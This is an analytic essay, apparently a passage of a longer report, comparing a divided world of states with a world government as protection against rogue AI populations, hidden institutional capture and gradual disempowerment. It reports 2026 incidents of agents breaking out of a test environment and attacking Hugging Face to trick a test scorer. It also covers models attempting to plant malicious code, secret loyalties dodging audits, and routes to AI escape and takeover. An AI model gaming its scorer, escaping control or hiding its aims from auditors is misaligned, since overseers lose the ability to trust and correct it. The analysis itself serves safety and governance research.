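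Large countries have also put pressure on financial havens. Under a law passed in 2010, the United States takes 30% of certain American payments to foreign banks that refuse to report their American clients. The threat works because banks need access to the dollar. Data centres depend on foreign suppliers too. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues found chip information used American-designed chips. A government that sheltered rogue AI could be unable to buy replacement chips, although this pressure would take years to have an effect and will weaken as other countries make better chips.

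The comparison is less reassuring about powerful countries. When about a hundred jurisdictions agreed to exchange information on bank accounts automatically, the United States stayed out. As a large haven, it could ignore pressure that small havens had to give in to.

Rogue agents could also use both kinds of haven at once. A company registered in one country could hold their money and rent computers in another, without the second country's government learning who the customer was. Removing the agents might then require cooperation from a government that has no data centres, in which case some of the 180 other states would matter again.

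### What a small haven could do

A haven's computing power limits how many agents can run there. In the earlier example, if the haven had room for only 500 agents, growth there would stop after about a year. Any further copies would have to run in countries that remove them. If the haven had 1% of the world's computing power, the rest of the world could match it by devoting about 1% of its own computing power to finding the agents, repairing the software they attack and tracing their payments.

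To become much more dangerous, the population would have to expand the haven or become far more capable with the computers it had. Other governments can see a haven importing chips and building power stations, but improvements made on existing computers are harder to monitor. Research that makes AI more efficient would let more agents run on the same machines, and the agents could use discoveries published by laboratories elsewhere.

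A haven's limited capacity offers less protection against attacks that need few agents. An AI in a small haven can break into computers on the other side of the world, and a design for a biological weapon takes little storage. In Sotala's scenario, an AI that is unusually good at biological attack would not need to own much of the world's hardware. A haven could also store the weights at almost no cost, so that a person or program could restart the population after governments had removed every running copy.

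A haven makes rogue AI very hard to eradicate, but humanity does not need to eradicate it to avoid a takeover. Governments already live with computer criminals in countries that refuse to extradite them. They could also live with a few thousand rogue agents, provided the agents could not grow strong enough to overpower everyone else or find a single catastrophic attack to carry out from the haven. The weakest-link rule therefore applies fully to eradication, but it applies to preventing a takeover only if the agents in one haven can eventually do one of those two things.

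### What the incidents of 2026 showed

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguishes four types of rogue behaviour: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration. These labels help show how far AI systems have already progressed towards forming a rogue population.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarised the investigations by OpenAI and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive was to learn how an automated scorer marked a cybersecurity test, so that they could trick it into accepting their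 answers.

The dates matter more than the motive for judging how quickly people could respond:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
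| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents are responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

The worst of the attack was over in about five days, but finding the source took twelve. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Both companies are based in the United States, and OpenAI had the evidence on its own systems, so borders did not cause the delay. A world government would have been just as late if it had relied on the same monitoring.

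A border did separate the people involved in an incident the month before. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Part of the three months may have passed before OpenAI knew, so the border may not explain the whole delay. But Australia, a rich country with a capable government, was not much of an independent check in this case, because it learned about an intrusion into its own system from the foreign company whose agent was responsible.

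Such delays matter more if agents can multiply quickly. At the 20% monthly growth assumed earlier, a population would grow by about 8% in twelve days and 73% in three months. If it doubled every week, it would more than triple in twelve days and grow about 8,000-fold in three months, provided the agents could find enough computers.

AI models have at least attempted infiltration. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The models acted against real people and organisations, and tried to trick humans into adding malicious code to an open-source software project. Many companies and governments may build on such a project, so a successful attempt could have given an AI access to systems in several countries.

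Full escape means an AI runs on computers its developer does not control. The Hugging Face agents did not fully escape. According to Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, and the agents neither copied them nor looked for other computers to run on. As a last resort, someone could have physically disconnected the machines. Hyperdimensional calls the agents rogue, but not "truly sovereign". Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) describes this as the difference between agents that go rogue on a task and agents that never stop.

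Havens did not matter in the Hugging Face case, because the agents were still running on their developer's systems. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how a rogue population would fare in a divided world. It does show that hundreds of agents can work together for days without their developer noticing, as a rogue population would need to do.

Experts disagree about how close the remaining step is. ABC News reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. CNAS writes, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." But Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that OpenAI's agents did what their training had rewarded, in a test environment with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company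 SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack negligence. They may well be right about the cause, but an agent that copied itself to other computers only to finish a task would be just as hard to remove as one that did so to survive.

### The RAND exercise on attribution

The people responding to an attack have to know who is behind it, and a world of rival states has more suspects. RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might handle this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025 with different participants. They played the senior American officials who advise the president on national security.

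In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

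In every run the participants argued about who had carried out the attack, because the best response depended on the culprit. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

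The haven calculation leaves out suspicion between states in a divided world. Even if every state were willing to remove rogue agents, they might lose a week, or start a war, because each suspected another of being behind the agents' actions. A clever AI could make this worse by planting false evidence. A single world government would have no foreign army to suspect, though its officials might still blame rebels or criminals.

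The participants thought some measures were worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also wanted a private channel to China to be already in place for this kind of emergency. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so governments would need a secure way to talk to each other as well as the will to do so.

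The exercise has limits. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. They represented one country, and nobody played China, so the exercise could not show whether China would have believed the Americans or helped them. After a week, the designers also settled who was responsible, which is less time than OpenAI needed to recognise its own agents.

### Countermeasures against an AI that has already spread

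If rogue AI has already spread around the world, one powerful country might try to stop it everywhere without waiting for the others. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways the United States might do this and found none of them reliable.

The most drastic response to a rogue AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, because each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and that the United States would need 50 to 100 to cover an area as large as its own mainland. Buildings would shield many computers, and the only way to find out how many would survive is to try it. The pulses would also damage the power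 grids and communications that people would need to fight back. Other nuclear states might retaliate, because the explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war.

A global internet shutdown would make it harder for agents to copy themselves and coordinate. The United States has some advantage in attempting one, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the central servers of the internet's address book have their headquarters there. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But copies of the address book elsewhere would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and an AI might not need it. Stopping traffic between the major networks would require control of companies in many countries, most of them probably outside the United States. Physically cutting every connection could not be done quickly enough to help, because there are more than a thousand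 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agents, and people would then have to hunt them down without the internet.

The third option is to release specialised AI that competes with the rogue agents for computing power or destroys them. Vermeer considers this speculative, and warns that humans might lose control of the new AI too.

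Some of these obstacles are political, and a world government could organise an attempt more easily. It would not have to fear that another state would mistake its electromagnetic pulses for an attack, and it could give orders to network companies everywhere. But this would not make the attempt likely to work, because the technical obstacles would remain. Computers would still be behind concrete walls, the internet would have thousands of alternative routes, and people would depend on the same electricity and communications as the AI.

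Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a particular data centre, because they could not reach an AI running all over the world. They are much more promising before the AI has spread that far. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) likewise recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures. While all the copies are in one country, that country can remove them without anyone else's permission, however many governments the world has. Once they have spread, every country with enough computing power to sustain them has to act.

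## The view that hidden capture of institutions favours many independent checks

A government can respond to rogue AI only if it still serves its citizens. After a hidden capture, it may no longer do so, even though ministers hold meetings and courts hear cases as usual. Insiders can't be relied on to raise the alarm, because the captor may control the people and systems responsible for raising it. On this view, humanity's best protection is to have many institutions that the captor does not control, and foreign states are among the hardest for it to capture.

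### How a captor could work from within

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. They think AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could make such a coup possible even in an established democracy.

Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. In October 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. A third official carried it out, but the refusals helped turn opinion against Nixon, who resigned ten months later.

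AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues call AI systems "singularly loyal" if they obey one leader or a small group, and think an institution could end up with such systems without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, an army rushes to deploy robots during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so some of the robots will obey an illegal order. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force, because the new ruler would not need the strikers' labour.

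An AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of a leading AI company is best placed to create one. This person would only have to corrupt the AI systems that do the company's own research. Those systems would build the same loyalty into the next generation, which would do the same in turn, until an army bought AI systems with that loyalty. The officers who deployed them might not know about it. Governments already rely heavily on AI for office work. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used it daily or several times a week.

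The third danger is exclusive access, where a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to develop weapons in secret or to hack the army's existing robots. They would not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it, and it tells them all at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. Officers who would have resisted then have reason to think nobody else will.

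Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties harder to find, because auditors would be searching with weaker AI than the people who hid them.

### Human captors and misaligned AI

If the plotters keep control of their AI, a few people end up deciding humanity's future. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, treats this disaster as a separate risk from AI takeover that could be comparably important. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the team's guesses for the chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over.

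Much of the argument still applies when a misaligned AI captures the institutions. An AI hiding its own aims behaves much like one hiding a loyalty to its maker, except that nobody intended it to. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI alongside hostile states, insiders and terrorists as a possible saboteur of AI systems, because it might tamper with the training of its successors to pass on its aims. Replacing people who could refuse orders with AI is just as dangerous in this case, and a human coup might prepare the way for an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues think that if a ruler's AI workforce is only pretending to be loyal, the coup might succeed until the AI systems seize power themselves.

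Unlike a human plotter, a misaligned AI may not need to gain exclusive access to the most capable AI, because it may already be that AI. It would still benefit if its developer kept it secret, since fewer outsiders could examine it.

Hidden capture is probably harder to detect when the captor is an AI. Evaluators can find an openly biased model by asking it political questions, but a hidden loyalty may never appear in a test. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only query a model missed its hidden loyalty when they didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when they did. Checks of the training data did find it. If the captor is human, auditors can at least list suspects and test for loyalty to each. A misaligned AI serves nobody, so auditors have no suspects to test for, and its aims might arise without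 anyone having planted them in the training data.

Borders may also protect less well against an AI than against a human dictator. A dictator in one country threatens rulers elsewhere, who have strong reason to resist. But if ten governments use copies of the same misaligned model, the copies might have the same aims and help one another.

### What separate states add

Suppose any government has a 30% chance of falling to a hidden capture over some period. A single world government would then leave humanity with a 30% chance of losing everything. With ten states whose fates are independent, the chance that all ten fall is about six in a million, but the chance that at least one falls is 97%. Some captures are therefore likely in a divided world, and its safety depends on whether it can survive them.

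A divided world has some advantages in resisting hidden capture, because whoever attempts it has to deal with a different army, legal system and set of officials in each country. Davidson and colleagues also point out that if coup leaders control only one state, others outside it could prevent them from making their rule permanent.

Outsiders can also investigate and publish what insiders cannot. Banerjee and Aarne mention the Volkswagen emissions fraud as an example of the risks of power without accountability. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official tests and reduced pollution during them, much as a secretly loyal AI might behave well under examination. European regulators had not stopped the fraud. Researchers from West Virginia measured the exhaust on the open road and published their results in 2014, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the deception to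 American regulators. It later agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the American case. American regulators had power over the German company because it wanted to sell cars in their country.

Critics of a captured government also need somewhere to go, and a world government would leave them no foreign country to flee to. When France's government sought an armistice with Germany in June 1940, Charles de Gaulle flew to London and organised resistance from there. But his movement also needed Britain to hold out and, later, Allied armies to land in France.

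Independent checks can also be domestic. Most of the measures Davidson and colleagues recommend would work within one country: oversight by the legislature, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that stop any one person from commanding too many military robots. A world government could adopt them all. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. A president who can dismiss inspectors and ignore courts still cannot dismiss another country's government. Separate states are therefore most useful when domestic checks have failed.

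### Ten observers and the power to act

Suppose ten outside observers, such as foreign intelligence agencies or research institutes, each have a 20% chance of detecting a hidden capture. If their chances are independent, the best-shot formula gives an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten rely on the same monitoring software, they may all miss the capture together, and their combined chance could be as low as 20%.

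More observers also raise more false alarms. Suppose each has a 5% chance of reporting a capture when there is none. The world can respond to any single alarm, or wait until two observers report a capture.

| Observers and rule | Chance of detecting a real capture | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One observer | 20% | 5% |
| Ten observers, one alarm is enough | 89% | 40% |
| Ten observers, at least two must agree | 62% | 9% |

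If false alarms are that common, a captured government can easily dismiss a true one as another mistake or as foreign propaganda. Waiting for a second observer to confirm an alarm makes it more credible, but this misses more captures and may take longer.

Detection protects nobody unless someone can act on it. If the ten observers belong to small countries that would have only a 10% chance of reversing a capture they had discovered, the chance of both detecting and reversing it is

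0.89 × 0.10 ≈ 0.09

A single observer with the same 20% chance of detecting the capture, but a 60% chance of then reversing it, would do better, with a 12% chance of success overall. Adding more observers to the ten countries can't make up the difference, because even certain detection would raise their chance of success to only 10%.

People inside the captured country may be able to act if they believe the warning. Their power shrinks as AI takes over their jobs, so a warning is much more useful while most soldiers are still human than after robots have replaced them. Otherwise, states that control something the captor needs would have to act. In *AI 2027*, foreign governments learn of the danger in time but have no such leverage.

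### Several suppliers for one government

Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. AI systems from different developers could then monitor one another, and a developer that had corrupted its own products would control only part of the army. A single national AI project would make this impossible. Its staff would also know far more than anyone else about how to hide a loyalty in an AI system, so outsiders could not check their work.

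The proposal by Davidson and colleagues has a weakness that follows from their own account of coups. Suppose four suppliers each provide a quarter of an army's robots, and one supplier has given its share a secret loyalty. If a few battalions can be enough for a coup, so can a quarter of the army, provided the rest stays out. Someone who is not behind the coup must therefore have the authority to order the rest to intervene. To reduce this risk, they propose dividing command among several people and giving the robots a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement.

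Four suppliers may also not be independent of one another. If all of them used one developer's AI to design their robots, that developer could corrupt the whole army. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the robots to come from different companies that use AI from different projects.

The same problem arises between countries that share a developer. They could reduce the risk by choosing different developers, but few countries have a leading developer of their own, and a government that avoids the best product to stay independent ends up with worse AI.

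Davidson and colleagues also accept that a single project could reduce other risks, because it would face less competition and could invest more in security. They recommend avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce those risks.

### An experiment on covert persuasion

Capture could also happen slowly. In another of the Forethought scenarios, a head of state uses AI to win elections by large margins, prosecute opponents selectively and gain so much influence over public opinion that he can dissolve the legislature. This would be much easier if AI could change voters' minds without their noticing.

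Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested that ability on 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

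The large effect of open persuasion fits other research. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat world championship debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

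But a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument about politics, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over to the real world.

This is moderately good news about slow capture. An attempt to win over an electorate with covert chatbots would probably make little progress, and it would have to be repeated in every country. Open persuasion is more effective, but journalists and political opponents can see it and reply.

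Most routes to slow capture do not depend on voters, so the experiment does not show that slow capture is unlikely to succeed. A secretly loyal army could carry out a coup that every citizen opposed. An official who consults an AI about the same decision every day gives it many more chances to influence them than someone who occasionally mentions economic policy to a chatbot. The AI could influence the official without arguing, by leaving the best option out of a briefing. That omission would count as manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), which distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them.

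Covert influence on the public can also take other forms. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines a field experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts debated Reddit users. A capture might also take years, and an eight-week experiment cannot show whether an effect would keep accumulating over that time. If it grew by 1 point every eight weeks, it would reach six or seven points in a year, enough to decide many elections, but if it faded or levelled off, it might never matter.

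### Small states, sequential captures and great powers

Small states may be easier to capture. A small government may have only a handful of people who understand its AI systems, and may buy all those systems from one company. But division can reduce the risk of total capture even if it makes each government much more vulnerable. Suppose a single world government had a 30% chance of being captured, while each of ten smaller states had a 60% chance. If their fates were independent, the chance that all ten fell would be only 0.6%. Capturing some small states, however, would give influence well beyond their borders. Makers of advanced chips around the world depend on machines from the Netherlands, for example.

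A captor could also take states one at a time, but each attempt risks exposure. If that risk is 20% per state, the captor has an 11% chance of taking ten states unnoticed and a 51% chance of taking three, which may be enough if they are the right three. Later captures may also be easier, because a captured intelligence service could assure its allies that nothing is wrong, and they would probably believe it.

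The objection is hardest to answer when the captured state is a great power. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues noted that all the leading AI developers were American, and warned that a coup in the country at the frontier of AI could eventually let its leaders control the rest of the world. If capturing one particular country is enough, the relevant risk is that country's own 30%, and the other nine states reduce it only as far as they can expose or reverse the capture.

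Davidson and colleagues suggest giving other countries a say before that happens, either by supporting AI development and chip production in several countries or by formal agreement. They would model the agreement on the one Roosevelt and Churchill signed in Quebec in 1943, in which the United States and Britain each promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without the other's consent. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the two countries' nuclear cooperation, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto, four years before it first tested a bomb of its own. Chip factories in other countries would give those countries leverage that the great power could not cancel as easily as a promise, at least until it had built its own factories.

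## The view that competition between states erodes human control

A hidden capture can take decades, but investigators can look for whoever or whatever is carrying it out. Competitive drift, which can be just as gradual, consists of separate decisions to rely on AI. People make these decisions mostly in public and for sensible reasons, so a foreign intelligence service that investigated would find no plot to expose.

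Relying on AI does not by itself mean losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a government that runs its tax office on AI but could go back to human staff has not permanently lost control. People could also be permanently disempowered while remaining numerous and rich.

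On this view, fragmentation helps cause the danger, because competing states have a reason to delegate to AI faster than any of them would like.

### Why institutions need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin with two reasons why institutions serve people. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, which is less visible but which they think may matter more, is that institutions cannot work without people.

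In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend as customers. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. A government that taxed AI companies and patrolled the streets with machines could ignore its citizens with few consequences.

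Culture depends on people too, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. If AI systems can write, spread and act on ideas, an ideology could flourish while harming every human it affected.

The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from sources such as oil and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can become more independent of their people. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive when a state depends less on taxes. Norway's government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, officials and workers, however, and there is no known example of a state that doesn't need its people at all.

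People would normally use one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI and distribute the revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, urges governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this kind of remedy shifts the burden to the state. Citizens would no longer be poor, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies enriched by AI could also spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would weaken the state's ability to correct the economy.

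Early adopters of AI would see little reason to stop relying on it. In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, the first companies and politicians to rely on AI succeed, and their competitors copy them. Later, if a board overrules its AI, the company's share price might fall because the AI had the better strategy.

### What rivalry between states adds

A country could accept slower growth to keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries did so, the states whose people had the least influence would end up with the most powerful economies. They quote MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

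Competition has previously changed how people govern themselves. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) examined why the sovereign territorial state prevailed over other forms of organisation in Europe. Such states had an advantage over their rivals because they could standardise weights and measures and had a greater capacity to wage war. That selection took centuries, though, and favoured institutions that still needed people.

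The pressure is probably strongest in the armed forces, where a slow decision can lose a battle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI should replace human operators. This would remove people who might refuse to act on a mistake. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A system built to respond within seconds would leave no time for such a judgment.

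### A delegation game between two states

A simple game shows how two governments can both delegate important decisions to AI even though both would prefer that neither did. Each state either restrains itself, by leaving these decisions to humans, who are slower, or delegates them. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result.

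| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by delegating. Whatever B does, A does better by delegating, and the same is true of B. Both therefore delegate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the two governments reach a worse outcome without wanting it or making a mistake.

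Repetition can rescue cooperation. Suppose the states play every year, and each values next year's payoff at w times this year's. If both restrain forever, each gets a total of 3 ÷ (1 − w). A state that delegates gets 4 until its rival finds out, and 2 a year afterwards because the rival then delegates too. If the rival takes k years to find out, restraint pays when

w^k ≥ 1/2

If discovery takes one year, w has to be at least 0.5, a threshold most governments would easily meet. If it takes three years, the threshold rises to 0.79. Verification therefore matters a great deal, but it would be difficult because a general who approves every recommendation an AI makes looks much like one who is still in command. The calculation also assumes that the game continues. If a few years of delegation gave one state a lasting lead, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it.

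Being the only state to delegate may also be worth less than 4. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the idea that a country must sacrifice regulation to compete, and cites nuclear power and biotechnology as fields where rules helped countries keep their technological lead. If AI were unreliable enough to reduce the sole delegator's payoff to 2.5, each state would do best to restrain itself as long as the other did. The game would then be a trust dilemma, like the one Katzke and Futerman see in the race to build superintelligence. But this incentive for restraint weakens as AI becomes more reliable, because delegating then causes fewer accidents and brings a larger advantage.

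Governments may ask AI models how to deal with rival states. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests models on safety dilemmas built as games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while negotiating with a rival. Grok 4.1 Fast advised accelerating, while Claude Opus 4.5 advised a limit. A single scenario with older models is weak evidence of what today's models would recommend, but it shows that a government's choice of model could affect the outcome.

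Delegating decisions to AI can improve cooperation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews an experiment in which groups had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when participants delegated their choices to an artificial agent, whether they picked a ready-made one or programmed it themselves. Two governments might likewise be better at keeping an agreement if they used AI negotiators, provided the governments could still dismiss them.

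### The production web

Companies can create the same pressure across borders. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about software that automates management. Companies that use it decide faster, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and eventually form a "production web" that can run without anything from outside. The web sells people many cheap goods, so nobody can easily show a court that it has done harm. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines don't.

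Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business and their economies boom. Stricter countries must then loosen theirs too or fall behind.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who worked on the idea with him, says that the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, explains such a process better than the conduct of any one firm.

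If this is right, shutting down one company or persuading one country to hold back would achieve little, because another would take its place. Critch adds that persuading a whole group to change its plans can be easier than persuading one member to leave it. For states, that favours a general agreement over restraint by one country. His stories illustrate the process but cannot show that real economies would behave this way.

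### Whether aligned AI would prevent drift

Several AI researchers who replied to Critch's post thought he had described ordinary misalignment. They asked why the owners would end up with nothing if each company's AI truly served them. An AI chief executive that cared about its shareholders would warn them of the danger, pay out profits when they asked and make sure they had food. Competition forces a company to produce efficiently but does not determine what its owners do with the proceeds.

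They also thought that looking after people would cost too little to make anyone lose the competition. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, one reinvests 95%, and each owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested. By the time the others' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, this owner's has grown about 6,900-fold, so the owner's share of the economy has fallen by less than a third.

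Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, the AI meets the board regularly at first. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer, even after the AI warns that it will understand the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can arrange it. His critics answered that an AI that keeps its owners content while moving further from what they want is a standard example of misalignment.

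Much of this dispute is about what to call the failure, but the practical question is how much time an owner loses by checking an AI's decisions. A school system can wait a week for a human to approve a new timetable, but a missile defence system may have only minutes. Drift away from human control is therefore most plausible where rivals punish delay immediately. A comment on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, would solve the problem. It would help, but a government at war might not dare to shut its AI down.

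Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, raises a different objection in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that most people could lose power once nobody needs their labour, but he expects that power to pass to the people who own capital and run governments and AI companies, which would not be an AI takeover. A few dozen people in the United States and China would control the leading systems. They would have truthful AI advisers, strong reasons to avoid their own downfall and repeated chances to cooperate. He guesses that, if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

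Davidson also makes the strongest case he can against his own view. Hundreds of officials, executives and owners might have to agree, and many might have adopted beliefs that justify carrying on. Verification could also fail. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of a rival's AI to check that it will keep a promise, but the rival would refuse because the inspector might pass on its secrets. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely.

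Formal authority also may not be enough to keep leaders in control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. But kings did not lose that power quietly. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. This history gives little reason to expect a similar loss of power to go unnoticed.

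### What a world government would leave unsolved

Uniting the world would end the delegation game between states, since there would be no foreign rival to fear, but other reasons to delegate would remain. Besides geopolitical competition, Kulveit and colleagues list two incentives for governments to adopt AI: it makes administration cheaper and faster, and it gives rulers more control, because machines do not form factions or refuse orders on principle. A world government would have both incentives, and it would still have to restrain its own companies, as in the race to superintelligence.

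Two papers from 2026 describe how humans could gradually lose control without any rivalry. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a loop inside institutions in which officials come to see human deliberation as a harmful delay and delegate more, people lose the skills they no longer use, and eventually nobody can challenge the AI's decisions. *The Veto Variable* argues that a single AI with a correctly specified aim of promoting human welfare could lead to the same result, because it might find that the best way to promote welfare is to leave people with formal authority that has no effect.

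Both arguments are theoretical, and neither establishes how strong the effect would be. They do show that removing competition between states is not enough to preserve human control. If a world government drifted away from human control, its citizens would also have no foreign country to look to as an example of an alternative.

### When separate states can keep an alternative alive

States in a divided world can try different rules and compare the results. One country might let AI judges decide small claims while its neighbour keeps human judges, and each could see which courts people trusted. If the experiment went badly, the neighbour would still have trained judges and a working system for the first country to copy. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes drift as a build-up of delegations that are often individually rational, but it also says that humanity's resilience has historically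 come from having many parts that fail in different ways.

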